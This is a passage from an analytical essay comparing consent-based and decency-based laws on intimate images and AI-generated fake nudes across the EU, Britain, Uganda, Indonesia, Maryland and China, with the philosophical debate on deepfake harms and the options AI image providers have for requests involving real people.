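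Request D therefore remains lawful in principle. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* notes that the measure allows synthetic intimate material when everyone depicted has consented. But under the recitals, a system intended for intimate images of real people should be able to reliably collect and demonstrate their consent while complying with data protection law. General-purpose providers can avoid that work by refusing to generate any realistic nudes of identifiable people, and many probably will.

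It is less clear whether the ban covers private users. Tech Policy Press reported that it would also stop users from intentionally creating such content. The final text forbids a "deployer" from using a system for that purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a fake nude of his colleague at home may therefore be liable only under national criminal law. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

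The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. Large providers risk far larger fines, but they are less likely to have built a product for nudification.

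Britain created a criminal offence instead. Since 29 June 2026, anyone who makes or supplies a "thing", including software or an online service, for use as a generator of fake intimate images has faced up to three years in prison under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied it for that use, so a company cannot avoid liability by labelling its nudification tool a swimwear app. Directors who consented to the offence or connived in it are also liable.

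British law makes consent part of the defence, not part of the definition of a generator. To use the defence, the accused must prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The operator of a site that makes nudes only of verified, consenting adults may therefore still have to defend it in court. It is unclear when a general-purpose model, which can make almost any picture, counts as supplied for making such images.

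### Moral standards inside consent laws

Consent decides whether an intimate image is lawful, but legislators must first define which images are intimate, and they often rely on ideas of decency. The American Act borrows an earlier statute's definition, which covers genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples and sexually explicit conduct, as Willkie's *Congress passes TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. The recitals to the EU ban name female breasts, nipples and areolae. Neither list includes a man's chest, so a man who minds being shown shirtless gets no protection. If the wrong were only the lack of consent, nothing would justify treating men and women differently. The difference reflects a convention about which bodies may appear bare in public.

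English law uses a longer list. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, an intimate state includes exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, even if underwear covers them, and anything a reasonable person would consider sexual. The Act excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", except breastfeeding. It therefore probably covers an edit that puts the woman in Request C in her underwear, but probably not one that puts her in a bikini on a beach, though both may show the same amount of skin. The EU ban covers neither edit if the underwear hides her intimate parts and the pictures show no sexual activity. Neither law protects the woman whose veil the user removed.

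South Korea's test sounds the most moralistic, since the altered material must be in a form that may cause "sexual desire or shame". The Supreme Court considered the same phrase in a related offence after a man secretly filmed a woman in leggings on a bus. An appeal court had acquitted him, partly because leggings were everyday clothes and the woman had described displeasure rather than shame. In December 2020 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal, holding that sexual shame can take the form of anger, fear, helplessness or humiliation, and that clothing which exposes no skin doesn't rule it out.

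On that reading, the Korean law could cover a bikini edit that the EU ban leaves out, so a standard with roots in modesty may protect consent better than a list of body parts. The term "sexual shame" still matters, because a woman who is furious rather than ashamed shouldn't have to persuade a judge that her anger counts. In 2022 an expert committee at South Korea's Ministry of Justice recommended removing the term from the law.

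### Both kinds of law in one country

None of these countries replaced its obscenity law when it adopted an offence based on consent. South Korea's Criminal Act still punishes people who distribute obscene material. In the United States, the *Miller* test remains in force, and Congress put the new offence into section 223 of the Communications Act of 1934, which also punishes obscene communications. The indecency rules that the Supreme Court struck down in *Reno* came from the same section. The EU ban does not change national obscenity laws.

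Britain's 2026 Act contains both kinds of rule. Alongside the generator offence, it criminalises possessing or publishing pornography that realistically depicts strangulation, or sex between people who are, or pretend to be, certain relatives. Ministers had not brought those pornography offences into force by August 2026. Supporters defend them mainly on the basis of harm, arguing for instance that such material makes violence against women seem normal, so the offences are not morality-based in Devlin's sense. But the Act still bans this material for what it shows rather than for a lack of consent. A performer may keep a recording of herself if nobody was harmed without consenting to the harm, but she may publish it only to the others who took part.

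The strangulation offence will apply if a reasonable viewer would think the people shown were real. A convincing AI picture of imaginary adults could meet that condition. An English user who makes Request A breaks no consent-based law but may commit an offence by keeping the picture if it shows prohibited content.

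## When have decency laws been used against the people depicted?

A law that applies regardless of consent can be used against the person in a picture as well as the person who leaked it. Uganda's government openly used such a law against people in leaked pictures for several years.

### Uganda and Tanzania

In 2013 someone threatened to publish nude photographs of Judith Heard, a Ugandan model, unless she paid $3,000. She refused, and the photographs appeared online. When they spread again in May 2018, the authorities took action against Heard, as Citizen Digital's *Naked selfies. Blackmail. Then it got worse* (2018) recounts. She believed the pictures came from a stolen phone or laptop and said she had never sent them to anyone.

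Police charged her under the Anti-Pornography Act 2014. Section 2's definition of pornography included any representation of a person's sexual parts "for primarily sexual excitement" and did not mention consent. The offences in section 13 included producing, publishing, broadcasting and abetting pornography. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million shillings (about $2,800), or both, according to ARTICLE 19's *Uganda* (2021).

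The government's Pornography Control Committee enforced the Act, and in June 2018 it issued arrest warrants for eight people, including Heard. Its chair, Annette Kezaabu, said the committee would pursue whoever had leaked a woman's pictures if the woman could prove her claim. Kezaabu didn't believe Heard, whose conduct she said "looks very deliberate". A police spokesman said the case against Heard would probably be very weak unless they found her missing devices.

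Police arrested Heard that August. She was still on bail without a court date when she told her story to the BBC the next year, in Hemery and McCool's *'I want to stand up for every woman experiencing abuse'*. In July 2018 a court sent a 23-year-old student to a maximum-security prison in Kampala to await trial, though she was later released, according to APC, a network of groups that campaign on internet rights.

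One of the cases may have involved a fake. A photograph showed a policewoman partly undressed in her uniform, and she said a former boyfriend had doctored it. Kezaabu told reporters that a woman could be both victim and perpetrator, and asked, "why did she take it in the first place?" Kezaabu assumed that the photograph was genuine. The colleague in Request B, whose fake nude a stranger could now make in seconds, would face the same problem under a law like Uganda's.

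The Act could also hurt women who never went to court. In 2014 a former partner of the singer Desire Luzinda published intimate pictures that she had sent him during their relationship. Simon Lokodo, the minister for ethics and integrity, ordered her arrest. She avoided arrest but apologised publicly for what she called a "moment of madness". CIPESA's *Countering Nonconsensual Sharing of Intimate Images* says the minister's threats forced her to apologise. At a press conference in 2019, with Kezaabu beside her, the actress Becky Jjuuko apologised to the nation for pictures that, she said, someone she trusted had shared. In *Twice Shamed* (2021), the Ugandan lawyer Bigirwa saw no effort to hold the people who shared such pictures to account.

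The Act's critics had gone to court in 2014. On 13 August 2021 five judges of Uganda's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the definition of pornography, the offence itself, the committee's powers and the provision on warrants for search and arrest. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Constitutional court quashes pornography offence* sets out the reasons in the lead judgment, by Justice Frederick Egonda-Ntende:

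- The Act banned any "indecent show" without explaining what made a show indecent, so officials could apply it inconsistently. The judge rejected the petitioners' complaint that other terms, such as "sexual parts", were also too vague.
- The government had not shown what harm would follow if people could publish sexual images.
- Even if the aim was to protect women and children, the government had not shown that banning pornography served it. The ban was therefore an unjustified limit on freedom of expression.

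The second reason comes close to Hart's view that a state must show harm before it punishes people. None of the three reasons depends on what happened to Heard or Luzinda. The ruling protected women in their position by abolishing the offence for everyone, including the men who had leaked the pictures.

The government appealed. An official told the Daily Monitor (*Govt team stuck in pornography fight*) that the committee could no longer arrest anyone and was reduced to radio talk shows. Four Ugandan scholars and lawyers (Kakungulu-Mayambala, Solomon and colleagues, 2021) argued that the country's other civil and criminal remedies were not enough for victims, and called for a new law aimed specifically at people who distribute intimate images without consent.

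Journalists reported in 2022 that women in Tanzania had been punished over leaked images. The Cybercrimes Act 2015 forbids anyone to publish pornography through a computer system or "cause" it to be published. A prosecutor could argue that a woman who sent a picture to her boyfriend caused its publication if it later leaked. Most such laws set a maximum penalty, but this Act sets a minimum of seven years in prison, a fine of at least 20 million shillings, or both. Press reports are weaker evidence than a judgment, and they can't establish how Tanzanian courts would interpret "cause".

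### Indonesia: a recorded phone call

Baiq Nuril's case concerned an audio recording, though it is often grouped with cases of leaked pictures. Nuril worked in the office of a state high school in Mataram, on the island of Lombok. The headmaster repeatedly phoned her to talk about sex, and she recorded one of the calls. The recording later spread among colleagues and beyond, and the headmaster reported her to the police.

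Prosecutors charged Nuril under Article 27(1) of Indonesia's law on electronic information and transactions, which banned distributing or transmitting indecent electronic content or making it accessible. Accounts differ on who circulated the recording. Nuril said a colleague had copied it from her phone and passed it on. The Mataram District Court acquitted her in July 2017, finding that she had not distributed it. In September 2018 the Supreme Court reversed the acquittal, holding her responsible because she had let the colleague copy the file. It sentenced her to six months in prison and a fine of 500 million rupiah (about $35,000).

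In July 2019 the Supreme Court refused to reopen Nuril's case. Later that month, after a public campaign, President Joko Widodo granted her an amnesty with parliament's approval. The amnesty did not change the offence itself, but in 2024 legislators added exceptions for people who share indecent content in self-defence or in the public interest.

Nuril's case only partly fits the pattern, because the headmaster spoke the indecent words. He was recorded without his consent, so a consent-based law that protected people's voices might have let him bring a complaint against her. She would then have needed a defence like the "reasonable excuse" in English law. The Indonesian woman who was sentenced to three years as the "object or model" of a video is a clearer example of a person punished for being depicted.

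### Maryland: a teenager and two friends

A case from the United States makes it harder to blame religion or weak courts for what happened in Uganda, which is mostly Christian, and Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim. In *In re S.K.* (2019), the Court of Appeals of Maryland considered a 16-year-old girl who had sent a sexual video of herself to two close friends, aged 16 and 17. The conduct it recorded was legal at her age.

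The friends fell out a couple of months later, and the video spread through the school. The 17-year-old boy took the other girl with him to report S.K. to the police officer stationed there. He testified that he wanted S.K. to get help. The other girl testified that he had spread the video himself, which he denied, and had boasted that S.K. would go to jail.

The officer then met S.K. and read her rights to her, but never told her that she was a suspect. She cried, and thought he had come to stop the video from spreading. She gave him a written statement admitting that she was in the video and had sent it only to her two friends.

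Prosecutors charged S.K. with filming a minor, distributing child pornography and displaying an obscene item to a minor. They had not charged either friend when the case was heard. The juvenile court dismissed the filming charge, because nobody had shown that she did the filming, and upheld the other two. It ordered about three weeks of electronic monitoring and put her on supervised probation, with weekly drug tests and an anger-management class. She did not have to register as a sex offender.

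On appeal, her lawyers argued that the legislature had passed the child pornography law to protect minors from exploiters, so the "person" who distributes an image could not also be the "minor" shown in it. Six of the seven judges disagreed. The statute applied to "a person", which includes a minor, and the judges refused to add an exception that the legislature had left out. They also upheld the obscenity finding, ruling that a video on a phone was a "film".

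Judge Michele Hotten dissented. She argued that the law existed to protect children like S.K., who had missed a month of school after the video spread, and that it made no sense to prosecute her under it. Hotten drew on a dissent by three judges in a 2017 Washington State case, in which the state's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a 17-year-old boy for sending a woman an unsolicited sexual picture of himself. The three judges argued that courts should presume legislators who write a law to protect a class of people do not mean to punish members of that class for their own victimisation. That argument is harder to make in the Washington case, because the boy had wronged the woman who received the picture.

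Child pornography laws differ from ordinary decency laws because their purpose is to prevent abuse, regardless of what the child agreed to. The state also had a serious argument that any such image can reach adults who trade in them, no matter who first sent it. That risk is a good reason for everyone, including AI providers, to keep such images from being made or spread, but it doesn't explain why the girl in the video should be on probation.

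The majority itself saw "compelling policy reasons" to treat teenage sexting differently and urged the legislature to act. One delegate had already introduced a bill to stop prosecutions of under-18s for making or distributing such images. He admitted it was too broad. It would have protected a boy who passed a girl's video around a school as fully as it protected the girl.

The reform that passed was narrower. The Maryland General Assembly's *Juveniles – Sexting* (2021), which took effect that October, makes sexting a mitigating factor, or reason for leniency, when a juvenile court deals with these offences. Under the current state code (*Courts and Judicial Proceedings §3–8A–35*), judges may impose community detention or commit the child to custody only in extraordinary circumstances, and no child goes on the sex offender register. The leniency covers children who sent images of themselves,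 alone or with the recipient, and children who received and kept them. It doesn't apply if the child was coerced or did not consent to the conduct, or if sender and recipient are more than four years apart in age.

So Maryland now distinguishes a girl who sends her own picture from a classmate who forwards it, but only after a court has found an offence. A judge could still find that a girl distributed child pornography by doing what S.K. did.

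### China: ten days for a covert picture

In July 2025 Chinese media reported on MaskPark, a Telegram group with reportedly more than 100,000 members, where men traded secretly taken pictures and videos of women, including their own partners and relatives. Chinese obscenity law could apply to the explicit material, but many covert pictures show a clothed woman on a train or at home and are not obscene. Taking those was usually punished under the law on minor public-order offences, which allowed at most ten days' detention and a fine of 500 yuan (about $70). A revision in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 1,000 yuan.

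In the same year, police in Lanzhou were pursuing writers of erotic fiction for Haitang, a website based in Taiwan, on suspicion of producing or disseminating obscene material for profit. Much of the fiction was about love between men, and many of the writers were women in their twenties. A court in Anhui province had reportedly sentenced one of the site's successful authors to four and a half years in prison in December 2024.

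Many Chinese women compared the two cases online. The comparison is a little unfair, because the writers earned money from their work and Chinese law punishes obscenity for profit much more severely. Neither case involved charges against anyone for appearing in a picture. But the difference in penalties is hard to explain if the law is meant to protect people. The novelists, like the AlienChat developers, risked years in prison over fictional characters, while a man who secretly photographed a real woman with her clothes on risked ten days.

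### How a complaint becomes a confession

A woman who reports a leaked picture has to tell the police enough for them to act. If producing or publishing sexual material is itself a crime, much of what she tells them is also evidence against her.

| What she tells the police | Under a law against producing or publishing obscene material | Under a consent-based law |
|---|---|---|
| She is the woman in the picture | Connects her to illegal material | Identifies her as the victim |
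| She took it herself | May admit production | Admits nothing |
| She sent it to one man | May admit publication | Shows how he got it |
| She never agreed to his posting it | Gives her no defence | Helps to prove the case against him |

S.K. thought her written statement would help an officer stop the video, but it also gave prosecutors the evidence they needed that she was in the video and had sent it.

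A woman's legal risk depends on which acts the statute bans. In Japan and India, the offence is distributing the images rather than producing them, so a woman whose pictures were stolen from her phone has a good defence. Uganda's Act also banned production, so Heard's account of the theft addressed only part of the charge. That is also why Kezaabu could ask the policewoman why she had taken a photograph at all.

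The police also find it easier to charge the woman than the man who leaked the picture. Jimmy Haguma, who headed the Ugandan police's cybercrime unit, told CIPESA that blackmailers often use stolen phones and send only text messages, which makes them hard to trace. The police can identify the woman because she has come to the station and given her name.

Blackmailers benefit when the law can punish the person depicted. A man who threatens to publish a picture normally risks being reported by his victim. If reporting him could send her to prison, she is less likely to do it, and paying him looks safer. Lindsey Kukunda, who runs Not Your Body, a Ugandan website for people affected by sexual harassment, advises women never to go to a police station alone to report a case. Women who heed this warning may not go at all.

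If a woman reports a fake nude of herself and the police don't believe it is fake, she has drawn their attention to what looks like a genuine one. She faces this risk even though she neither made nor sent the image, which ought to make a fake easier to report.

### Misuse or bad design?

A defender of decency laws can reply that these cases show bad policing. The Ugandan Act banned publishing and trafficking in pornography, which the men who leaked the pictures had done. It did not require the committee to pursue Heard instead. In Maryland, too, prosecutors could have chosen not to charge S.K., and Hotten criticised them for charging her.

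Bigirwa's proposals best support this reply. She fiercely criticizes the Act, but she wanted the government to enforce it against people who share intimate images without consent, which it could have done without waiting for a new law. Animesh Boxi's conviction in India shows that this approach can work. He had uploaded his girlfriend's pictures, and most of his sentence came from the obscenity provisions. Uganda lost this option a few months after Bigirwa's article appeared, when the court annulled the offence.

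Better enforcement alone would not have been enough. Bigirwa also wanted parliament to amend the Act to make sharing without consent an express offence and to clarify the definition of pornography. Without an amendment, a woman who took her own picture could still have been charged with producing pornography. A sympathetic official might decline to prosecute her, but she could not count on it. The man who leaked the picture could also point out that any evidence she gave against him would incriminate her.

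The Maryland case is the hardest to attribute to misuse of the law. Six judges applied the words of the statute as they understood them, with evident discomfort, and ruled against the girl in the video. Officials in Uganda chose badly when deciding whom to charge, but they could charge the woman in the picture only because the law made her a possible offender.

Legislators could keep the obscenity offence but exempt an adult shown in a picture that someone else shared without her consent. Devlin, who wanted the law to respect privacy as far as it safely could, might well have accepted this. The exemption would bring consent into a morality-based law, much as the Indonesian parliament's researchers suggested for the Pornography Law. It would not help a woman who chose to publish her own picture, because the case against her rests entirely on public morality.

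### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how many Ugandan women the police have arrested after their intimate pictures were shared without consent. Bigirwa found no clear statistics even on how many women had had their pictures shared this way, and an activist told CIPESA that there was "no proper documentation of these cases". The eight warrants of 2018 cover only one committee's actions in one month, and not all of the eight people were women with leaked pictures.

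Maryland keeps better records. *Juveniles – Sexting* (2020), from the Maryland Department of Legislative Services, reports that the state's circuit courts sentenced nobody under 18 for these offences in the 2019 fiscal year. But that figure comes from a database of criminal sentences, which probably wouldn't include juvenile proceedings like S.K.'s.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Heard, Luzinda and Jjuuko were famous, which is partly why officials made examples of them and reporters covered their cases. A woman whom the police quietly sent home, or who paid her blackmailer, does not appear in the record. Reporters are also less likely to cover the routine conviction of a man who leaked a picture than the arrest of his victim. These cases therefore cannot show whether decency laws are used more often against the people depicted or against those who expose them.

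## Is consent enough as a standard across cultures?

A consent-based law would have treated Judith Heard as the victim of a crime. But for consent to work as a provider's worldwide rule, people with different sexual morals must be able to accept it, and the provider must have some way to apply it. Fakes are a hard case because it is less obvious than with real images what the person shown loses.

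### What a fake takes from someone

A fake nude shows a body that software invented, so it doesn't let strangers see the woman's own body as a leaked photograph does. *Privacy, harm, and illusory genitals* (Koplin, 2025) argues that a fake can't genuinely violate privacy if the event never happened and a real picture of the person would look significantly different. Koplin still thinks the emotional and reputational harm can justify legal intervention, but he objects to Australia's federal offence because it puts real and fabricated pictures in one category. *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (Koplin and Bhatia, 2026) acknowledges that victims often feel that others have seen them naked. Koplin worries that a law treating fakes like leaked photographs could strengthen that belief and make the harm worse.

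Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, defends the privacy account. He points out that English privacy law protects information because it is private, whether or not it is true. If a woman's naked body is a private subject, he argues, every picture of it is private too, including an inaccurate one. He also makes a practical argument that if privacy law covered only true facts, a gay teenager threatened with exposure would have to discuss in court whether he was gay, which is what he wants to keep private.

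The practical argument is stronger. Koplin could accept that a woman's body is nobody else's business and still deny that a fake reveals anything about it. But under his separate categories, someone would have to establish whether a picture was real or fake. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), a study of victims' experiences, links much of their distress to worries about credibility and the burden of showing that the images were artificial.

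A third account treats fakes as lies. In *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, George sets out how victims could sue for defamation. Keren-Paz objects that a court must then find that the picture would lower the woman depicted in the eyes of "right-thinking" people, which lends official support to the prejudice that hurts her. This test would also make her protection depend on local attitudes to sex.

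Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, argues that anyone who makes pornography of a person needs that person's consent, even if the picture reveals nothing and deceives nobody. In her first example, a hidden camera films a couple having sex in a rented flat. They consented to the sex but not to the recording, so she concludes that a sexual image needs separate consent. The recording is *of* them both because it looks like them and because their bodies physically caused it. Both connections can survive editing. Adding a filter to a nude photograph, for example, doesn't remove the need for consent. New content or a new setting can also turn an ordinary picture into pornography. A deepfake does this to a woman's photograph, so its maker needs her consent.

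Benn's argument also explains a British case that Blum-Dumontet describes. A stalker posted Charlotte Hooper's ordinary selfies on pornographic websites and invited explicit comments. He did not need to alter the selfies, because the setting made them sexual.

People with very different morals could accept Benn's rule. Someone who considers all pornography sinful and someone who sees nothing wrong with it can both agree that making pornography of an unwilling person is wrong. The first person will just think the rule doesn't go far enough.

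### A fake that nobody else sees

Carl Öhman imagined a man who makes a sexual deepfake from a woman's public photographs, using technology that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else can ever see it. In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that the man still wrongs her, much as a trespasser wrongs a homeowner without damaging anything, because he has made a decision about her likeness that was hers to make. Kirkpatrick thinks a private sexual fantasy is different because it comes from the man's own imagination, whereas the deepfake uses data taken from her. He doubts that Öhman's appeal to the oppression of women fully explains the wrong, because a rich, white, heterosexual man would have the same complaint. But he admits that he has no decisive answer for readers who don't share the intuition that the man wrongs her.

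Keren-Paz would impose no liability for a fake that its maker keeps to himself. He regards it as a fantasy in physical form and thinks policing fantasies is oppressive. In his view, the wrong begins when the maker tells the woman or someone else about it. If the picture gets out, he thinks the maker should be liable even if he never meant to share it, just as a landowner can be liable for water that escapes from a reservoir. McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak disagree and would make creation a crime whether or not the victim knows.

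A provider can refuse Request B without settling this dispute. Even if a man shouldn't be punished for his fantasy, as Keren-Paz argues, it doesn't follow that a company must illustrate it. A real provider also can't offer Öhman's guarantee, because the user can copy the finished picture.

### Who decides what is intimate?

Benn writes about pornography, but pictures that few people would call pornographic can do as much damage. In Chayn's interviews, half of them with survivors of image-based abuse, participants described losing jobs, leaving education, being forced into marriage and facing violence from relatives after pictures circulated, and some feared that their families would kill them.

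Chayn's *Taxonomy of images and content women consider private, intimate, or harmful* covers much more than the earlier examples of uncovered hair and unrelated men. Where a picture was taken and who receives it can also matter. A photograph taken in a bedroom may be intimate even if the same pose would be acceptable in a restaurant. Even a voice note can be dangerous in families that think unrelated men shouldn't hear a woman's voice. The actor Ayesha Omar lost work after someone shared her holiday photographs from Thailand, according to The Express Tribune's *Ayesha Omar reveals how image-based abuse harmed her career, mental well-being*.

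Chayn sought out survivors, so its interviews show what can happen but not how often. Batool's *Expanding Concepts of Non-Consensual Image-Disclosure Abuse* also found a broader range of abuse in Pakistan than in Western settings, and sometimes more severe effects. That study drew on interviews with victims, relatives and investigators, and on cases observed at a law enforcement agency.

The women disagreed about whether uncovered hair is intimate, so adding it to a list of intimate body parts would not solve the problem. One survivor in Islamabad was uncomfortable with anyone sharing photographs of her without her headscarf. Another, in Britain, thought it "problematic" to treat uncovered hair as intimate, especially in the law of a non-Islamic country. Others followed the rules on covering out of fear and resented them.

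Australia's provision on religious and cultural attire handles this disagreement better than a list, because it depends on what each woman consistently wears in public. Chayn knows of no other country with such a provision. Suppose a guest photographs two sisters at home with their hair uncovered. One wears a hijab in public and the other never does. If the guest posts the pictures without asking, the first sister may have a complaint under this provision, but the second does not. A decency law against uncovered hair would treat both sisters' pictures alike, and would also stop the first sister from posting her own, which the Australian law allows.

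A broader idea of intimacy need not bring back decency law, because the person shown sets the boundary and can change it. Family pressure may still influence her choice, but the law doesn't add to that pressure by punishing her.

The word "consistently" in the Australian provision may exclude a woman who covers her hair in her home town but not at university, and many of Chayn's participants presented themselves differently to different audiences. The Act also still depends on whether an ordinary person would expect privacy, so the public keeps some influence.

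Chayn would go further and have platforms remove any picture of a woman if she objects to it, even if she just dislikes how she looks, so nobody would have to define intimacy. French law already comes close. Blum-Dumontet explains that it requires consent to publish a picture of an identifiable person in a private place, and that consent to one use, such as posting in a Facebook group, doesn't cover another, such as advertising. But a low threshold is more suitable for removing pictures than for sending people to prison. The British participant who objected to classing hair as intimate suggested a separate offence for non-sexual pictures, so that courts would not treat them like explicit ones.

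Families could regain control through the complaints process. Chayn wants friends and relatives to be able to report pictures, because they are often the first to see them. But a father could then report a picture that his daughter chose to post. Chayn's answer is for the platform to ask the woman herself, if it can reach her.

The woman in an uploaded photograph can't tell an image generator where her boundary lies, so the generator needs a cautious default. For Request C, it could refuse to remove a headscarf from a real person's photograph while still making pictures of imaginary women with uncovered hair. This would protect the woman in the photograph without treating uncovered hair as indecent.

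Some writers would restrict fakes of real people whether or not they are intimate. *Grok's digital fakes of real people are criminal assault* (Feldman, 2026) proposes a ban on using anyone's photograph to make a fake image intended to depict that person. Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, extends the concern to cloned voices. A rule that broad would cover many harmless images and some that a democracy needs.

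### Imaginary people, the dead and politicians

Under a consent rule, fulfilling Request A wrongs nobody, and Keren-Paz agrees that nobody should be liable in tort for such a picture. A provider that makes consent its only rule has therefore sided against Devlin and Robert George on Request A, even though they would agree with it about Request B.

An AI-generated image of an imaginary person can resemble a real one. In *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast by DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles explains that a model trained heavily on one celebrity may produce a close likeness from a generic prompt. Keren-Paz would hold the distributor liable if viewers would reasonably take the invented woman for a real one, whatever the distributor intended. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), however, an English court dismissed a defamation claim by a woman who resembled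 the model in a pornographic advertisement. Keren-Paz replies that the model in that case was a real person who had agreed to appear. An invented woman has no such interest to weigh against that of the real woman she resembles.

A fake can also involve two real people. A former performer told MIT Technology Review that she had run her new professional headshot through a face-recognition program and found one of her old videos with another woman's face on her body. On Benn's account, both women's consent was needed, because the performer's body physically caused the image even if viewers can't recognise her. Benn accepts that the causal link between a person and an image can be too weak to require consent, as when a single pixel of someone's photograph supplies a skin colour, so having pictures in a model's training data doesn't necessarily give someone a claim over everything it produces.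 But she doesn't say how strong the link must be.

The dead can't consent either, though they may have left instructions. *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* considers therapists who use deepfakes of dead relatives in grief counselling. It says they should respect an objection made in life and, where possible, ask for consent before death. When the dead person's wishes are unknown, it would allow a deepfake that clearly benefits the patient. Sexual images call for a stricter default, because they rarely offer a comparable benefit. Benn argues that nobody can consent to pornography on another person's behalf. If that holds after death, a widow could not authorise pornography depicting her husband.

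Consent is the wrong standard for pictures of politicians, because it would let them veto any that ridiculed them. Blum-Dumontet reports that Denmark's proposed right over one's likeness therefore exempts caricature and satire, unless the imitation is misinformation that can cause serious harm. Sexual satire is harder to judge. In 2015 a leaflet for a rock concert in Israel showed the politician Ayelet Shaked half undressed, with an armband that somewhat resembled a swastika. Keren-Paz considers the armband a fair, if vile, comment on her politics, but objects to the undressing because it had nothing to do with her views or conduct. He would allow a sexual caricature of a politician whose own sexual behaviour was the issue.

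A pornographic deepfake can harm the person it depicts even if it is labelled as fake. When one of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread, she could tell that the body wasn't hers, but she was still hospitalised with palpitations and anxiety, and afterwards she censored what she posted. Keren-Paz's test of relevance would distinguish an attack like that from satire, but applying it requires a judgment about politics. Knowing whether the person consented doesn't provide that judgment, and an image filter is unlikely to make it well.

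### Can consent hide coercion?

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon criticised consent on different grounds. She argued that obscenity law treated pornography as a moral problem when it was about men's power over women. A woman may agree to appear because she is poor or afraid. Linda Boreman, the star of *Deep Throat*, later said that her husband had forced her to perform. MacKinnon also argued that pornography makes inequality sexually exciting and so harms women who never appear in it. In 1983 she and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a city ordinance that would have let women sue over both harms. Under it, a signed contract would not have been enough to disprove coercion.

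Other feminist writers apply similar arguments to deepfakes. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, places deepfakes in a longer history of using images against women. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* classifies pornographic deepfakes made without consent as hate speech, even when the maker has no political aim. Both arguments support refusing Request B, which a consent rule already forbids. MacKinnon's argument about women as a group also applies to Request A, which involves no performer who could be coerced.

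Liberals reply that forced agreement isn't consent, so evidence of coercion is a reason for a stricter test of consent, not for abandoning consent as the standard. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Defending Pornography* (1995) that it insults women to assume they cannot freely choose to make or watch sexual material. Liberals also ask for proof that pornography causes the wider harm. Keren-Paz cites a review of 20 years of research that found an association between pornography and non-sexual violence but could not establish causation.

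Liberals also worry about enforcement. In 1992 Canada's Supreme Court reinterpreted obscenity law to focus on harm, especially to women. Within months, Toronto police charged a gay and lesbian bookshop with selling a lesbian magazine.

MacKinnon's point about coercion still holds despite the liberal reply, because a stricter test of consent helps only if someone can apply it. Her claim about harm to all women is too uncertain to justify a ban on every sexual image of an imaginary adult. But a provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a legislature needs, because it doesn't imprison anyone. It can, for instance, decline to make images that present sexual violence as exciting.

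### A photograph and a claim of permission

Requests B and D can look identical to a provider, even with a ticked box saying that the woman agreed. Redmiles says that researchers have barely studied how well face recognition works on generated pictures. It is also unclear whose recognition should count: the woman's, her friends' or that of strangers who know her only online. Even a perfect match would not show that she agreed. A cryptographic label could record her consent, but only if every platform that handled the picture preserved it.

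Accepting terms of service is no substitute for consent. Benn notes that people often accept them without understanding them or having a practical way to refuse, and argues that sexual consent can't be a blank cheque. Meta recently released an Instagram feature that let users generate images of people from their public accounts, then withdrew it after protests. A public account is poor evidence of consent, and Redmiles notes that some people have to make theirs public for immigration checks.

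The provider could refuse every intimate image of a real person. If it assumes all uploaded photographs show real people, it can apply this rule without investigating anyone's consent, though prompts that name or describe someone are harder to catch. But it would then have to refuse the woman in Request D. If the provider refused to depict real people at all, she couldn't get an ordinary portrait either, and satirists couldn't depict their subjects.

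With an *enrolled likeness*, she could prove her identity with a document and a live face scan, and the model would make intimate pictures of her only at her own request. She would get her picture, but someone would hold a record linking her name and face to her wish for explicit images. A leak could expose her to blackmail. In a country that punishes people for producing pornography, the record could be evidence against her, much as S.K.'s statement was. The check also wouldn't show that she is acting freely, since a controlling partner could be standing beside her.

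Other registers list people who don't want their likeness used. Redmiles mentions that Civitai, a site that hosts image models, said people could opt in to have it block models of their likeness. If such a register relies on face scans, the colleague in Request B must give biometric data to a company whose product she has never used in order to be protected.

The third option is to trust the user and act on complaints. The woman in Request D would have to do the least at first, but other people could later get her pictures removed by reporting them. Redmiles describes campaigns of mass reporting against sex workers. Chayn suggests checking an account's reporting history, which would catch a campaign more easily than a single vindictive former partner. The colleague is even worse off, because by the time she learns of the picture, it may be on a site that ignores removal requests. Acting on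 complaints therefore works better for platforms that host pictures than for companies that generate them.

Refusing intimate images of real people is the easiest of these rules to defend for a general-purpose model. The woman in Request D could still make her image with a camera, while the colleague may never regain control of a fake once it spreads. A separate service with enrolled likenesses could be reasonable where the law doesn't threaten its users and the operator keeps very little data.

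None of these rules binds people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Redmiles and her colleagues interviewed 28 members of online communities that make sexual images with AI. Three described making images of people without their consent, and several others said they had refused such requests. Moderators said members resisted rules on sexual content but became more willing to comply when reminded that the hosting platform could close the community or that the TAKE IT DOWN Act might apply.

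## What do AI providers' rules say now, and whose values do they express?

All the large AI providers prohibit the fake nude in Request B. They disagree about explicit images of imaginary adults. The companies that refuse such images rarely explain why, so it is hard to tell from their content policies whether they object to sexual material or fear the consequences for themselves.

### OpenAI's two documents

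OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban non-consensual intimate content and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They don't ban sexual content between adults.

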